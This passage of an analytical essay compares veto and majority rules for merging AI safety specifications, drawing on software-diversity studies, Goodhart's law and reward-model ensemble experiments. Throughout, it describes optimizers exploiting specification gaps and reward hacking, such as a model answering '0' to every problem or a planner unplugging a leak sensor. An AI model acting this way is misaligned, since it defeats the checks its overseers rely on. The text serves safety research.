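A hierarchy, in their terms, is an organisation where each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved. It accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee but does less work, because the first rejection ends the review. A verifier could likewise check a proposed plan against one specification at a time and stop at the first violation. With the example's rates, it would check a hazard against 1.25 specifications on average and a safe act against 4.1, instead of all five. The saving applies only to checking,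 since people must still write all five specifications.

The cost condition also assumes that m and r stay the same whatever the merging rule, which is doubtful if authors know the rule in advance. An author who expects four colleagues to catch what she misses might take less care, and one who knows that her objection alone will stop the laboratory might narrow her prohibitions. Sah and Stiglitz concede that members' errors can depend on the organisation, but they defend fixed error rates for a simple case in which each member receives a single yes-or-no signal about a project. If the signal is right more often than not for both good and bad projects, voting according to it is best under every threshold. This defence may not extend to authors drafting formulas, who have many more choices than yes or no.

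### Hazards that most people forget

So far we have assumed that every hazard is equally easy to miss. The previous section's experiments suggest otherwise, since independently written programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how this can happen even when no programmer copies another. They define θ(x) as the proportion of a large population of programmers whose program would fail on input x, which later writers call the *difficulty* of the input. For specifications, θ is the proportion of potential authors who would miss a given hazard.

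Draw n authors at random from this population and let them work separately. For any one hazard their errors are independent, so all n miss it with probability θⁿ. Over all hazards, the chance that a conjunction lets one through is the average, E[θⁿ]. Because θⁿ curves upwards, this average is at least (E[θ])ⁿ, the value that independence would predict. For two authors the excess is exactly the variance of θ:

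E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin still lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Independence requires θ to be the same in every case that arises in use, so a low error rate does not guarantee it.

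Now suppose that 20% of hazards are hard to spot, and that each author has an 80% chance of missing a hard hazard and a 5% chance of missing an easy one. A storage rule that the brief never hints at might be one of the hard ones. The average chance of a miss is still 20%, so testing authors one at a time would not reveal the change. But when one author misses a hazard, the chance that it is hard rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance that a second author also misses it rises from 20% to 65%.

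Restrictive errors can cluster in the same way, because some safe acts look dangerous to almost everyone. If each author has a 0.02 probability of forbidding any given act among 90% of the safe acts, and a 0.82 probability for any act among the other 10%, the average is again 0.1. The next table compares the two situations.

| Rule | Hazards through, equal difficulty | Hazards through, mixed difficulty | Safe acts blocked, equal difficulty | Safe acts blocked, mixed difficulty |
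|---|---|---|---|---|
| One author alone | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Conjunction (5 of 5) | 0.032% | 6.6% | 41% | 18.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 14.7% | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 5.8% | 18.9% | 0.86% | 9.6% |

Conjunction loses far more in proportion, letting hazards through about 205 times as often as before. It still stops two thirds of the hazards that one author alone would let through, while the majority rule hardly improves on a single author. But clustering also makes conjunction block fewer safe acts, because when several authors object to the same harmless act, their vetoes overlap instead of adding up.

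Conjunction now beats four of five once w exceeds 1.02; previously, w had to exceed 51. No value of w makes the majority rule best in this example, because four of five does better whenever w is above 0.17 and two of five does better whenever w is below 0.65. Unanimous approval is also much weaker evidence of safety. A safe act is now only about 12 times as likely as a hazard to receive it, down from 1,845, so an organiser who fears a catastrophic accident should be less willing to trust five agreeing authors. These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen, but more generally, errors shared by most authors favour the veto when a few authors do not make them.

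The advice to hire more authors and relax the veto works poorly here. Requiring eight of eleven approvals, which looked better than conjunction on both errors, now lets 16.8% of hazards through, against 6.6% for five authors with vetoes. A large group can still relax the veto a little, but the required share of approvals has to stay above the θ of the hardest hazards, which is 80% here and which nobody knows in advance. If every author keeps a veto, it would take 29 authors to bring the share of hazards let through back to 0.032%, and they would block about half of all safe acts.

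The problem can arise even when there is no hazard that most authors miss. Eckhardt and Lee work through a case where at most 10% of programmers would get any given input wrong and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut that rate by more than five orders of magnitude. When difficulty varies between inputs as they assumed, the vote cuts it by about two, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice and chose these distributions for illustration.

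The model averages over all the teams that an organiser might have drawn, so a particular team can do much better or worse. It also assumes that inputs arrive at random at fixed rates, which suits a flight computer better than a system that looks for gaps.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Hazards can vary in difficulty for structural reasons, even when the specifications' authors share no blind spot. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports an effect he calls error masking in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. One output was the "or" of several conditions, so an error in one condition could affect the output only when all the others were false. The same inputs made those other conditions false in every program, so the programs' errors appeared together even when the underlying mistakes were unrelated.

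Prohibitions in a specification combine in the same way, because a behaviour is forbidden if any clause forbids it. Suppose each author omits any given clause with probability 0.2. A solvent fire might violate two clauses, one on temperature and one on vapour, and an author who omits clauses independently would miss it only 4% of the time. The acid on the wrong shelf violates one clause, so the same author would miss it 20% of the time. Every author working from that brief is more likely to miss the acid than the fire, so their errors concentrate on the acid.

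Bishop also measures overlap with the dependency factor, which is the rate at which two versions fail together divided by the rate that independence predicts. In the mixed example, the factor is 3.25 for two authors, and the corresponding ratio for all five is 205. An organiser who compares authors only in pairs could therefore badly underestimate how much shared failures weaken a conjunction.

Some overlaps are smaller than chance would predict. In the reactor programs, Bishop found pairs of faults that never caused a joint failure, because one could only produce a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0. He also describes an extension of the difficulty model by Littlewood and Miller, in which programmers using different methods find different inputs hard. Suppose two authors each miss 20% of hazards. One works from accident reports and misses 5% of one half of the hazards and 35% of the other half.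 The other works from equipment manuals and has the opposite weakness. Both would miss the same hazard 1.75% of the time, compared with 4% under independence and 6.25% if they had worked from the same reports and shared the same weak half. Mixing methods helps most when a single objection is enough to block an act.

Reviewing everyone's work against a common set of test cases has the opposite effect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the tradeoff between making each program more reliable through testing and possibly leaving the programs less diverse. Suppose a shared review fixed every miss among the easy hazards in the mixed example and none among the hard ones. The average author's miss rate would fall from 20% to 16%, but requiring all five specifications would still let 6.6% of hazards through.

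### A jury that gets worse as it grows

Condorcet's conclusion also fails when problems vary in difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tension between his two premises, independence and competence. Voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, and these common causes make them err together. Considering one problem at a time, with all its common causes held fixed, restores independence. But some problems will then be so misleading that most voters get them wrong, so the competence premise fails. The same tension applies to specification authors who have read the same brief.

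Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give an example in which half of all problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with each voter right 49% of the time. A single voter is right on 74% of problems. The majority of a very large group is right on only half, because it gets every easy problem right and every misleading one wrong. In general, a large majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which the average voter is equally likely to be right or wrong.

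For the hazards in the mixed example that limit is 80%, so a majority vote among many authors would let 20% through, the same as a single author. Three authors voting by majority let 18.5% through, but five let 18.9% through and seven let 19.3% through, so each pair added after the third author makes the result slightly worse. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their cases, where seven programs were best. They proved that a majority vote is on average no worse than a single program if no more than half of programmers would fail on any one input. That proof doesn't cover this example, because 80% of authors miss each hard hazard.

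Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem. Majorities of larger groups are right more often, though still fallible, if voters are at least as likely to face a problem on which their accuracy is a given amount above one half as one on which it is the same amount below. That assumption may be reasonable for general knowledge. It needs evidence for omissions from a safety specification, because when a danger slips most people's minds, most of them are wrong about it. Coding agents can fail in this way too. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 programming tasks, and most of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks.

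### Two channels or three

For decades, safety engineers have chosen between a veto and a majority vote when designing circuits that shut down dangerous machinery. In a one-out-of-two system, either of two monitoring channels can stop the plant. In a two-out-of-three system, the plant stops when at least two of three channels signal a shutdown. If stopping the plant is like forbidding a behaviour, the first system corresponds to requiring both of two specifications and the second to a majority vote among three.

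If each channel misses a real emergency 10% of the time, independently of the others, the pair misses 1% of emergencies and the trio 2.8%. Bishop likewise calculates that the trio is up to three times as likely as the pair to be unsafe. If each channel also raises a false alarm 10% of the time when nothing is wrong, the pair stops the plant needlessly 19% of the time and the trio 2.8%.

The right system depends on whether stopping is safe. A reactor can usually shut down safely, though it loses output. Eckhardt and Lee, who had flight control in mind, assumed that no such safe state exists and counted the loss of a critical function as a failure even when the system detected it. Letting any one specification veto a behaviour likewise is safe only if the AI has something harmless to do instead. A laboratory robot is more likely to meet that condition if it stops before opening a flask than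 if it stops halfway through a reaction that needs cooling.

Hardware channels can also fail together, for instance when they share a power supply or the same technician miscalibrates them all. Engineers commonly allow for this with a *common-cause factor*, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that disable all channels at once. If each channel fails on demand with probability q, a one-out-of-two system fails with a probability of roughly βq + ((1 − β)q)², and a two-out-of-three system with roughly βq + 3((1 − β)q)². If q is one in a thousand and there are no common causes, the first system fails once in a million demands and the second three times. If β is 5%, those figures rise to 51 and 53. Common causes then account for nearly all failures, and the choice between the two systems hardly affects how often they fail to respond to an emergency.

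The merging rule matters more for specifications. The common-cause factor treats a shared failure as total, which is apt for a power outage, but an omission is often common among authors without being universal. A veto is worth its drawbacks in those cases. If the brief and the world model leave a danger out entirely, θ is close to 1 and no threshold catches it. If four people in five would forget the danger, requiring all five specifications still stops it 67% of the time, while a majority vote stops it 6% of the time.

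## What changes when an AI searches for the best permitted behaviour?

The error rates so far apply to behaviour that arises without regard to what the specifications allow. But an AI system that plans a laboratory's day compares the plans that the merged specification allows and carries out the one with the highest score, for instance the one that finishes the most samples by evening. *Optimization pressure* is how hard the system searches for a high-scoring plan.

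Suppose the merged specification allows a million plans, one of which is harmful. A planner that picked a plan at random each day would do harm about once in a million days. But if the harmful plan finishes the most samples, a planner that compares all the plans and picks the one that finishes the most will choose it every day. Safety then depends on whether the specification allows any harmful plan that scores higher than all the safe ones, however rare such plans are.

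### One gap is enough

Let H now stand for the number of separate hazards within the system's reach, instead of the cost of one, and let q be the chance that the merged specification lets a given hazard through. A hazard that gets through is a gap. If errors about different hazards are independent, the specification has no gaps at all with probability (1 − q)ᴴ, so

P(at least one gap) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ

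The table takes q from the previous section's examples of equal and mixed difficulty, in which five authors each miss 20% of hazards on average.

| Rule | 10 hazards, equal difficulty | 100 hazards, equal difficulty | 10 hazards, mixed difficulty | 100 hazards, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (5 of 5) | 0.3% | 3.1% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 6.5% | 49% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 45% | 99.7% | 88% | over 99.9% |

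The majority rule gives almost no protection against a planner that can reach a hundred hazards and benefit from any of them, even though it lets through only 5.8% of hazards, compared with 20% for a single author.

The formula holds only if the hazards are separate, so two dangers that the same clause rules out count as one. Gaps may also cluster because a careless author misses several hazards at once, which makes a specification with no gaps more likely than the formula implies. The chance of at least one gap lies between q and H times q, no matter how the errors depend on each other. For the majority rule with ten hazards of equal difficulty, that range is 5.8% to 58%.

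H also grows with the system's abilities. A planner that only decides the order of experiments can cause few kinds of accident, but one that also adjusts heaters, orders chemicals and sends instructions to staff can cause many more. With equal difficulty, the majority rule is more likely than not to have a gap once there are at least 12 hazards, and conjunction once there are at least 2,166. With mixed difficulty, these thresholds fall to 4 and 11.

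Requiring all the specifications therefore only delays the failure. The length of the delay from adding another author depends on whether some hazards are easier to miss than others. If all hazards are equally easy to miss, each additional author lets the organiser tolerate about five times as many hazards at the same risk. In the mixed example, it is only about 1.25 times as many. Keeping the chance of a gap among 100 hazards below 1% would take six authors in the first case and 35 in the second, and the 35 authors' specifications would together block 56% of safe acts.

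### Ways round a mistaken prohibition

Search also reduces the harm from restrictive errors. If the specification forbids pouring between two open flasks, a capable planner can look for another way to move the liquid, such as a pump or a closed line. Conjunction with five authors blocks any given safe act 41% of the time. But if ten safe plans would achieve the goal, and conjunction blocks each independently with that probability, it blocks all ten only about once in 7,500 cases.

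One permitted harmful behaviour is enough to make the system unsafe, but the system becomes useless only if the merged specification forbids every safe way to do the task. An AI that searches harder is more likely to find a harmful behaviour that is permitted, and also more likely to find a safe one if any remain. Both effects favour requiring all the specifications over taking a majority vote, because requiring all of them rules out more behaviours, both harmful and safe.

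The second effect is fragile, because one clause can block many plans at once. Author 2's rule against having two flasks open blocks every plan that involves pouring, whichever flasks, robot arm or time of day the planner chooses. If all ten plans involve pouring, they are either all blocked or all allowed, and the chance of losing them all returns to 41%. Even if each author has only a 1% chance of writing a clause that covers all ten plans, conjunction blocks them all 4.9% of the time, about 370 times as often as if the plans were blocked independently.

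Conjunction can still be the better rule. With ten equally difficult hazards, all of them profitable, and the same 1% chance of a clause that covers every plan, moving from four of five to conjunction lowers the chance of a gap from 6.5% to 0.3% and raises the chance of having no plan from 0.1% to 4.9%. This is worthwhile if an accident is more than about three quarters as bad as having no plan. When behaviours were judged one at a time, an accident had to be 51 times as bad as a blocked act, even when half of all candidate plans were hazardous.

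A search for ways round a restriction can turn up either a harmless alternative or a gap in the restriction. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, says that when programmers penalise a system's best plan because it is undesirable, the next-best plan is often a very similar one just outside the penalty. In the article's example, programmers forbid an AI that pursues human happiness from giving people heroin. The AI turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list, and later to paying humans to administer heroin.

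In the laboratory, a planner that may not have two flasks open could use a pump. It could also rest a loose cover on each flask and let the vapour escape, if the world model counts a loosely covered flask as closed. Both plans satisfy Author 2's formula. His restrictive error has moved the search from a familiar routine to plans the authors may never have imagined. A veto can therefore add risk when it leaves other plans available.

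Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern: the system searches for whatever meets its criterion, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbours of a forbidden plan, and there is no exact definition of what people value. Tic-tac-toe fails these conditions because one can check every square, but a wargame can be complicated enough. The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which, among other tasks, designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to reserve a minimum share of its tonnage for fuel tenders. Eurisko generated the idea of using warships as the tenders, which proved useful in play and led to a change in the rules.

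### Goodhart's law and omitted considerations

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) analyses it with a model that resembles a merged specification. A regulator has a true goal G but can act only on a proxy M, and permits the states in which M exceeds some threshold. The paper distinguishes four ways in which selecting for M can break the connection between M and G.

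In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so a high score partly reflects the noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, noise accounts on average for half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches states unlike those in which people observed the connection between proxy and goal. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, a planner might unplug a leak sensor that a clause relies on. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the choice of proxy.

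Omissions mostly fall under extremal Goodhart. On an ordinary day, acid and acetone end up on separate shelves because the staff keep them there. An author who pictures such days may never notice that her specification lacks a storage rule, and a test on a sample of such days would not reveal it either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but optimizing too hard produces outputs that are no longer typical. The paper considers this variant harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

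The damage from further optimization depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If ξ is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes cases where the goal has the heavier tail and optimization stays useful, cases where it becomes useless, and cases where it does harm. For a safety specification, ξ includes the harm from everything the clauses leave out. A laboratory fire can cost thousands of times what a day's samples are worth, so assuming that ξ is normally distributed would be optimistic.

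*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective mentions only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimization settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and so improve its score. For example, a planner with one hour left in the day and an objective that mentions only samples will spend none of that hour cleaning the fume hood.

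They acknowledge that driving an attribute to its minimum need not be disastrous, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Suppose that any sufficiently large change to the world results in a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective then leaves the person worse off than any given level.

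In this model, the merging rule determines which considerations count as mentioned. If all five specifications are required, a consideration counts when at least one author remembers it, while a majority vote requires at least three authors to remember it. An AI searching for the best permitted behaviour would drive down any unmentioned consideration that competes with the score.

Unlike a term in an objective, a clause in a specification sets a floor or a ceiling, and optimization tends to push behaviour up to that limit. The leak formula requires the vessel to be sealed eventually, so a planner with other uses for its robot arm will seal it as late as it can. The majority rule also tends to weaken numerical limits. If five authors cap solvent vapour at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 parts per million, conjunction enforces 10 and the majority rule enforces 30. Vapour might stay below 10 on a typical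 day under either rule, but a planner that gains time by letting it build up will let it reach 30 under the majority rule.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute that the objective does not mention at its starting value, so any gain in score is a real gain. They concede that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In the second, people revise the objective at regular intervals and limit how fast the robot changes the world in between. This improves matters if the objective always mentions the attributes that people currently care about most and the robot lowers other attributes only when doing so raises its score. For a laboratory, the second remedy suggests planning in short stretches and letting the specification writers amend their specifications between them.

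The score may also be wrong about the behaviours that the specification allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates results by Skalse and colleagues on *hackable* pairs of reward functions, where one function ranks some policy above another and the second function ranks them the other way round. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every small adjustment to it, then any two reward functions that are not hackable rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is constant. Apart from that exception, an imperfect score therefore ranks some worse policy above a better one. On finite sets of policies, imperfect but unhackable scores exist, apart from a degenerate case. A merged specification shrinks the set of available policies, but usually not to a finite number.

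The paper proves a similar result for world models. On large sets of policies, a world model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking will reverse the order of some pair, barring trivial cases. Restricting the system to finitely many policies does not always prevent this. The specifications all use the same world model, so no threshold k protects against a plan that is safe only in the model. Planning over a shorter horizon helps more, and the paper derives a horizon length within which such errors stay below a chosen size.

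These theorems prove that misleading comparisons exist, but not that a system will act on them or that the outcome will be bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this point about hackability, which is not enough on its own to determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic.

### Maximizing and satisfying

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, comments below the Arbital article that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes one thing subject to ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". The reply is that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space anyway. In their guaranteed-safe plan, Dalrymple and colleagues try to avoid maximization in the specification itself. They rule out unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, because a specification should be fully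 satisfiable "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". They also warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when it governs a system that plans well.

An owner could ask for as many samples as possible, or for 40 samples by six o'clock. Under the second request, once a plan delivers 40, the system gains nothing by putting the acid beside the acetone to save a minute. But a system told to maximize the probability of finishing 40 samples can always look for another fraction of a percent, even though that probability can't exceed 1. So the owner has to specify a probability that counts as enough, such as 95%.

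Safe plans must also be able to reach the requested level. If they can finish only 35 samples, every plan that finishes 40 relies on a gap, and satisfying the request is as dangerous as maximizing. Conjunction makes this more likely because it removes more safe plans than the majority rule, so an owner who uses conjunction may have to ask for less.

The risk also depends on how the system chooses among satisfactory plans. If it picks one at random, the rarity of gaps matters again. Suppose one plan in a hundred is hazardous, and hazardous plans are no more likely than others to reach the target. With equal difficulty, a randomly chosen plan that the merged specification allows is hazardous about once in 1,700 days under the majority rule and once in 183,000 under conjunction. With mixed difficulty, the figures are about once in 470 days and once in 1,230. Conjunction is still safer, but the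 majority rule no longer fails nearly every time it has a gap.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Its average loss is close to zero when corrupt states are a small share of the total. Simpler randomisation, such as usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, does not give comparable guarantees.

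Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* draws at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a distribution of ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the need for it with a system told to make money on the stock market, which would do so regardless of whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer that uses the top tenth takes no action more than ten times as often as the ordinary distribution would. If a day of ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of being hazardous but permitted, a day of the quantilizer's behaviour has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. The guarantee weakens as the fraction shrinks, and drawing from the top millionth gives no guarantee against this hazard.

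SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, distinguishes goals stated as constraints from *satisficing*. A satisficing agent has an objective on which more is better, but stops before reaching the maximum. It still moves in the direction the objective rewards, so it may reach a gap in the specification before it stops. An agent whose goal is a constraint has no such direction, and the project's designs use additional safety criteria to choose among the behaviours that meet the constraint.

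However, a constraint alone does not make the choice random. A planner may return the first satisfactory plan it finds, or the one that uses the least energy, which makes energy a score to minimise. Random choice also runs into every gap if the system repeats it for long enough, but it leaves time to notice a near miss and amend the specification. A maximizer that goes straight to the gap may not leave that time.

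### Unprofitable hazards and weak search

The gap formula assumes that every hazard the planner can reach would raise its score, but many would only lower it. A fire that destroys tomorrow's samples lowers the score of any planner that counts them, so the search avoids it even if no clause forbids it. If only a share p of hazards raise the score, q in the formula becomes pq. With p = 10% and 100 hazards of equal difficulty, the chance of a gap that raises the score falls to 0.3% under conjunction and 44% under the majority rule, about the same as if H had fallen from 100 to 10.

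The value of p may not be small for the considerations that authors forget. Most precautions take time, space or materials, so leaving one out usually frees something that the planner can use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model relies on this mechanism, which operates even in a robot that lowers an attribute only when it gains something by doing so. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), on software that AI generates and improves for a particular task, reports that apparent performance gains often came from violating unstated requirements rather than from better designs. It proposes an auditor that periodically reads the whole program and turns such gaps into explicit checks. Harm that falls on others is especially likely to benefit the planner, since slow exposure of the cleaning staff to solvent vapour, for example, may never reduce the number of samples.

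A weak optimizer might also never find the gap. Suppose an optimizer draws N permitted plans at random and keeps the best, and that a share f of the permitted plans are harmful and outscore every safe one. It will choose a harmful plan with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. If f is one in a million, an optimizer that compares a thousand plans does harm 0.1% of the time, one that compares a million does so 63% of the time, and one that compares ten million almost always does. The majority rule may be good enough for the first optimizer, because harmful plans are so rare that it seldom draws one.

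Such a planner does not need to understand the gap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that keeping only the high-scoring outputs can be enough to make an error common, even if it was rare in the original model. A planner that reads the formulas and reasons about what they omit could need far fewer than a million attempts.

An argument for the majority rule that relies on the planner being weak also has to be made again for each new system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how true quality changes as models optimize a learned proxy. The models it studied were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, so its results were not expected to capture that behaviour, and it cautioned that its laws might break down for models that could. An organiser who adopts the majority rule on this argument would need to reconsider whenever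 the planner gets a better model or more computing time, even if the specifications have not changed.

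## Has either rule been tested against strong optimization?

No published experiment appears to have merged formal specifications by several authors and then let an optimizer search for the best behaviour the merged specification allows. The nearest experiments use substitutes, such as neural networks that score answers, automatic tests, or a formal specification from a single source. Several include a veto, but very few include anything like a majority vote.

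The closest formal work is a worked example in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). A system with several goals in temporal logic can maximize either the probability of meeting all of them or a weighted sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose one action meets both of two goals 40% of the time and neither otherwise, while another always meets exactly one, with equal chances for each. Whatever the weights, the second action has the higher sum, 0.5 against 0.4, but it never meets both goals. An optimizer may therefore act differently depending on whether its designers combine the goals into one specification or add their weighted probabilities. The example does not include independently written specifications or hidden hazards, and it uses a weighted sum rather than a majority vote.

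### Minimum, median and mean of reward models

A *reward model* is a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer. Developers train it on comparisons between answers and then optimize the language model to score highly on it. Like the author of a specification, a reward model can make mistakes, but it gives scores instead of permissions.

A pass mark turns a merged score into a permission. The lowest of five scores is above the mark only if all five are, so using the lowest score is the same as requiring all five specifications to agree (conjunction). The median is above the mark only if at least three scores are, so using the median is the same as a majority vote. The mean matches neither rule, because one very high score can outweigh four low ones.

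In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger "gold" reward model labelled the training data and graded the final answers in place of humans. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then used *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward models pick one, with n up to 12,500.

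Taking the minimum did not lead to *overoptimization*, where the gold score falls while the reward models' own score keeps rising, with either clean or flipped labels. Taking the mean led to it only with flipped labels. Coste and colleagues explain this with the usual argument for a veto: the minimum isn't inflated as long as one model does not overrate the answer, whereas a single model that overrates it can pull up the mean. But every merging rule raised the final gold score over that of an average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

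The minimum was less effective against reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself instead of choosing among its answers. It reduced overoptimization, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

A second study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), found no general advantage for the minimum. It also merged five reward models at a time, but trained them on human preferences. The five models in each ensemble differed in the random seed of their *pretraining*, the initial training on general text. Each ensemble selected one answer from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model.

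| Task and size of reward models (parameters) | Average single model | Median | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
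| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

The median, which corresponds to a majority vote, beat the minimum in five of the six rows, but by less than one percentage point each time. The choice of reward models mattered more than the rule. For summaries with the largest models, the mean of five reward models that shared their pretraining won 87.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for five that were pretrained separately.

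The two studies' results may differ because one searched far more answers. Coste and colleagues chose among up to 12,500 answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues compared the minimum with the other rules on at most 64. A veto's benefits might outweigh its drawbacks only when the search is thorough enough to find one model's errors. Flipped labels could instead explain the difference, since the mean held up against 12,500 answers when the labels were clean.

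Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can also disagree often when choosing the best of many outputs. The 25 largest summarization reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained averaged 71.4% accuracy on such data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Two with different pretraining picked the same summary out of two 78% of the time, but the same one out of 64 only 26% of the time. Some of that drop is inevitable with more summaries to choose from. Still, testing the models on ordinary cases would have given little indication of how often they would disagree about the best summary.

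Merging did not help where all the reward models shared an error. Assistants trained against them wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length under one objective and lost their numbers under another. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such exploits, which they say survived because every model in the ensemble rated them as improvements. Using the lowest of the five scores, which gives each model a veto, would not have stopped an exploit that all five scored highly. The lists may be a partial exception. Only three of the five models, when used individually for training, produced about as many lists as the mean did, so the other two may have favoured lists less. The published curves cover only the mean, so they do not show whether the minimum would have produced fewer lists.

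### More judges or more search

Recent work has made the role of shared errors more precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse n judges whose scores an optimizer averages to choose among K answers. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, then, apart from any constant bias, the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

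√(2v · log K), where v = σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

in expectation. More judges reduce v, but never below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, going from five judges to infinitely many lowers the bound by only 9%. Going from 32 answers to 12,500 raises it by 65%.

They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were that much better, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging several reward models reduces exploitation by bringing the merged score closer to the true one, but averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share.

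Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. For 44 problems, at least one of the answers was correct. Selecting answers by their minimum score found a correct one for 13 problems, selecting by the mean found one for 12, and using the best single judge found one for nine. With so few correct answers to find, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the rules.

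Averaging also failed to stop exploitation in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained a language model on the average verdict of four evaluator models, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the average verdict kept improving.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a literal majority vote. The model earned reward for answers that matched the most common answer among its own attempts. It learned to answer "0" to every problem, sometimes after its reasoning had reached the correct result, and earned full reward because all its attempts agreed. This particular failure can't occur if the specifications are finished before the planner starts, but it could return if the planner helps to draft or amend them.

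### Requiring several checks at once

Yes-or-no checks are closer to specifications than scores are. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with two criteria, correctness and one other. In one setting, the answer also had to be shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the other, a deliberately flawed check required the final answer to be negative, although only about 5% of the correct answers are.

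The paper compares three ways of combining two criteria. The average gives half credit for meeting only one of the two. The minimum gives credit only for meeting both, so it is a conjunction. The paper's own method, a gate, gives nothing for a wrong answer, half credit for a correct one, and full credit for a correct one that also meets the second criterion. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved at least once in four attempts.

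| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7 billion parameters | Brevity, 4 billion | Negative answer, 1.7 billion | Negative answer, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
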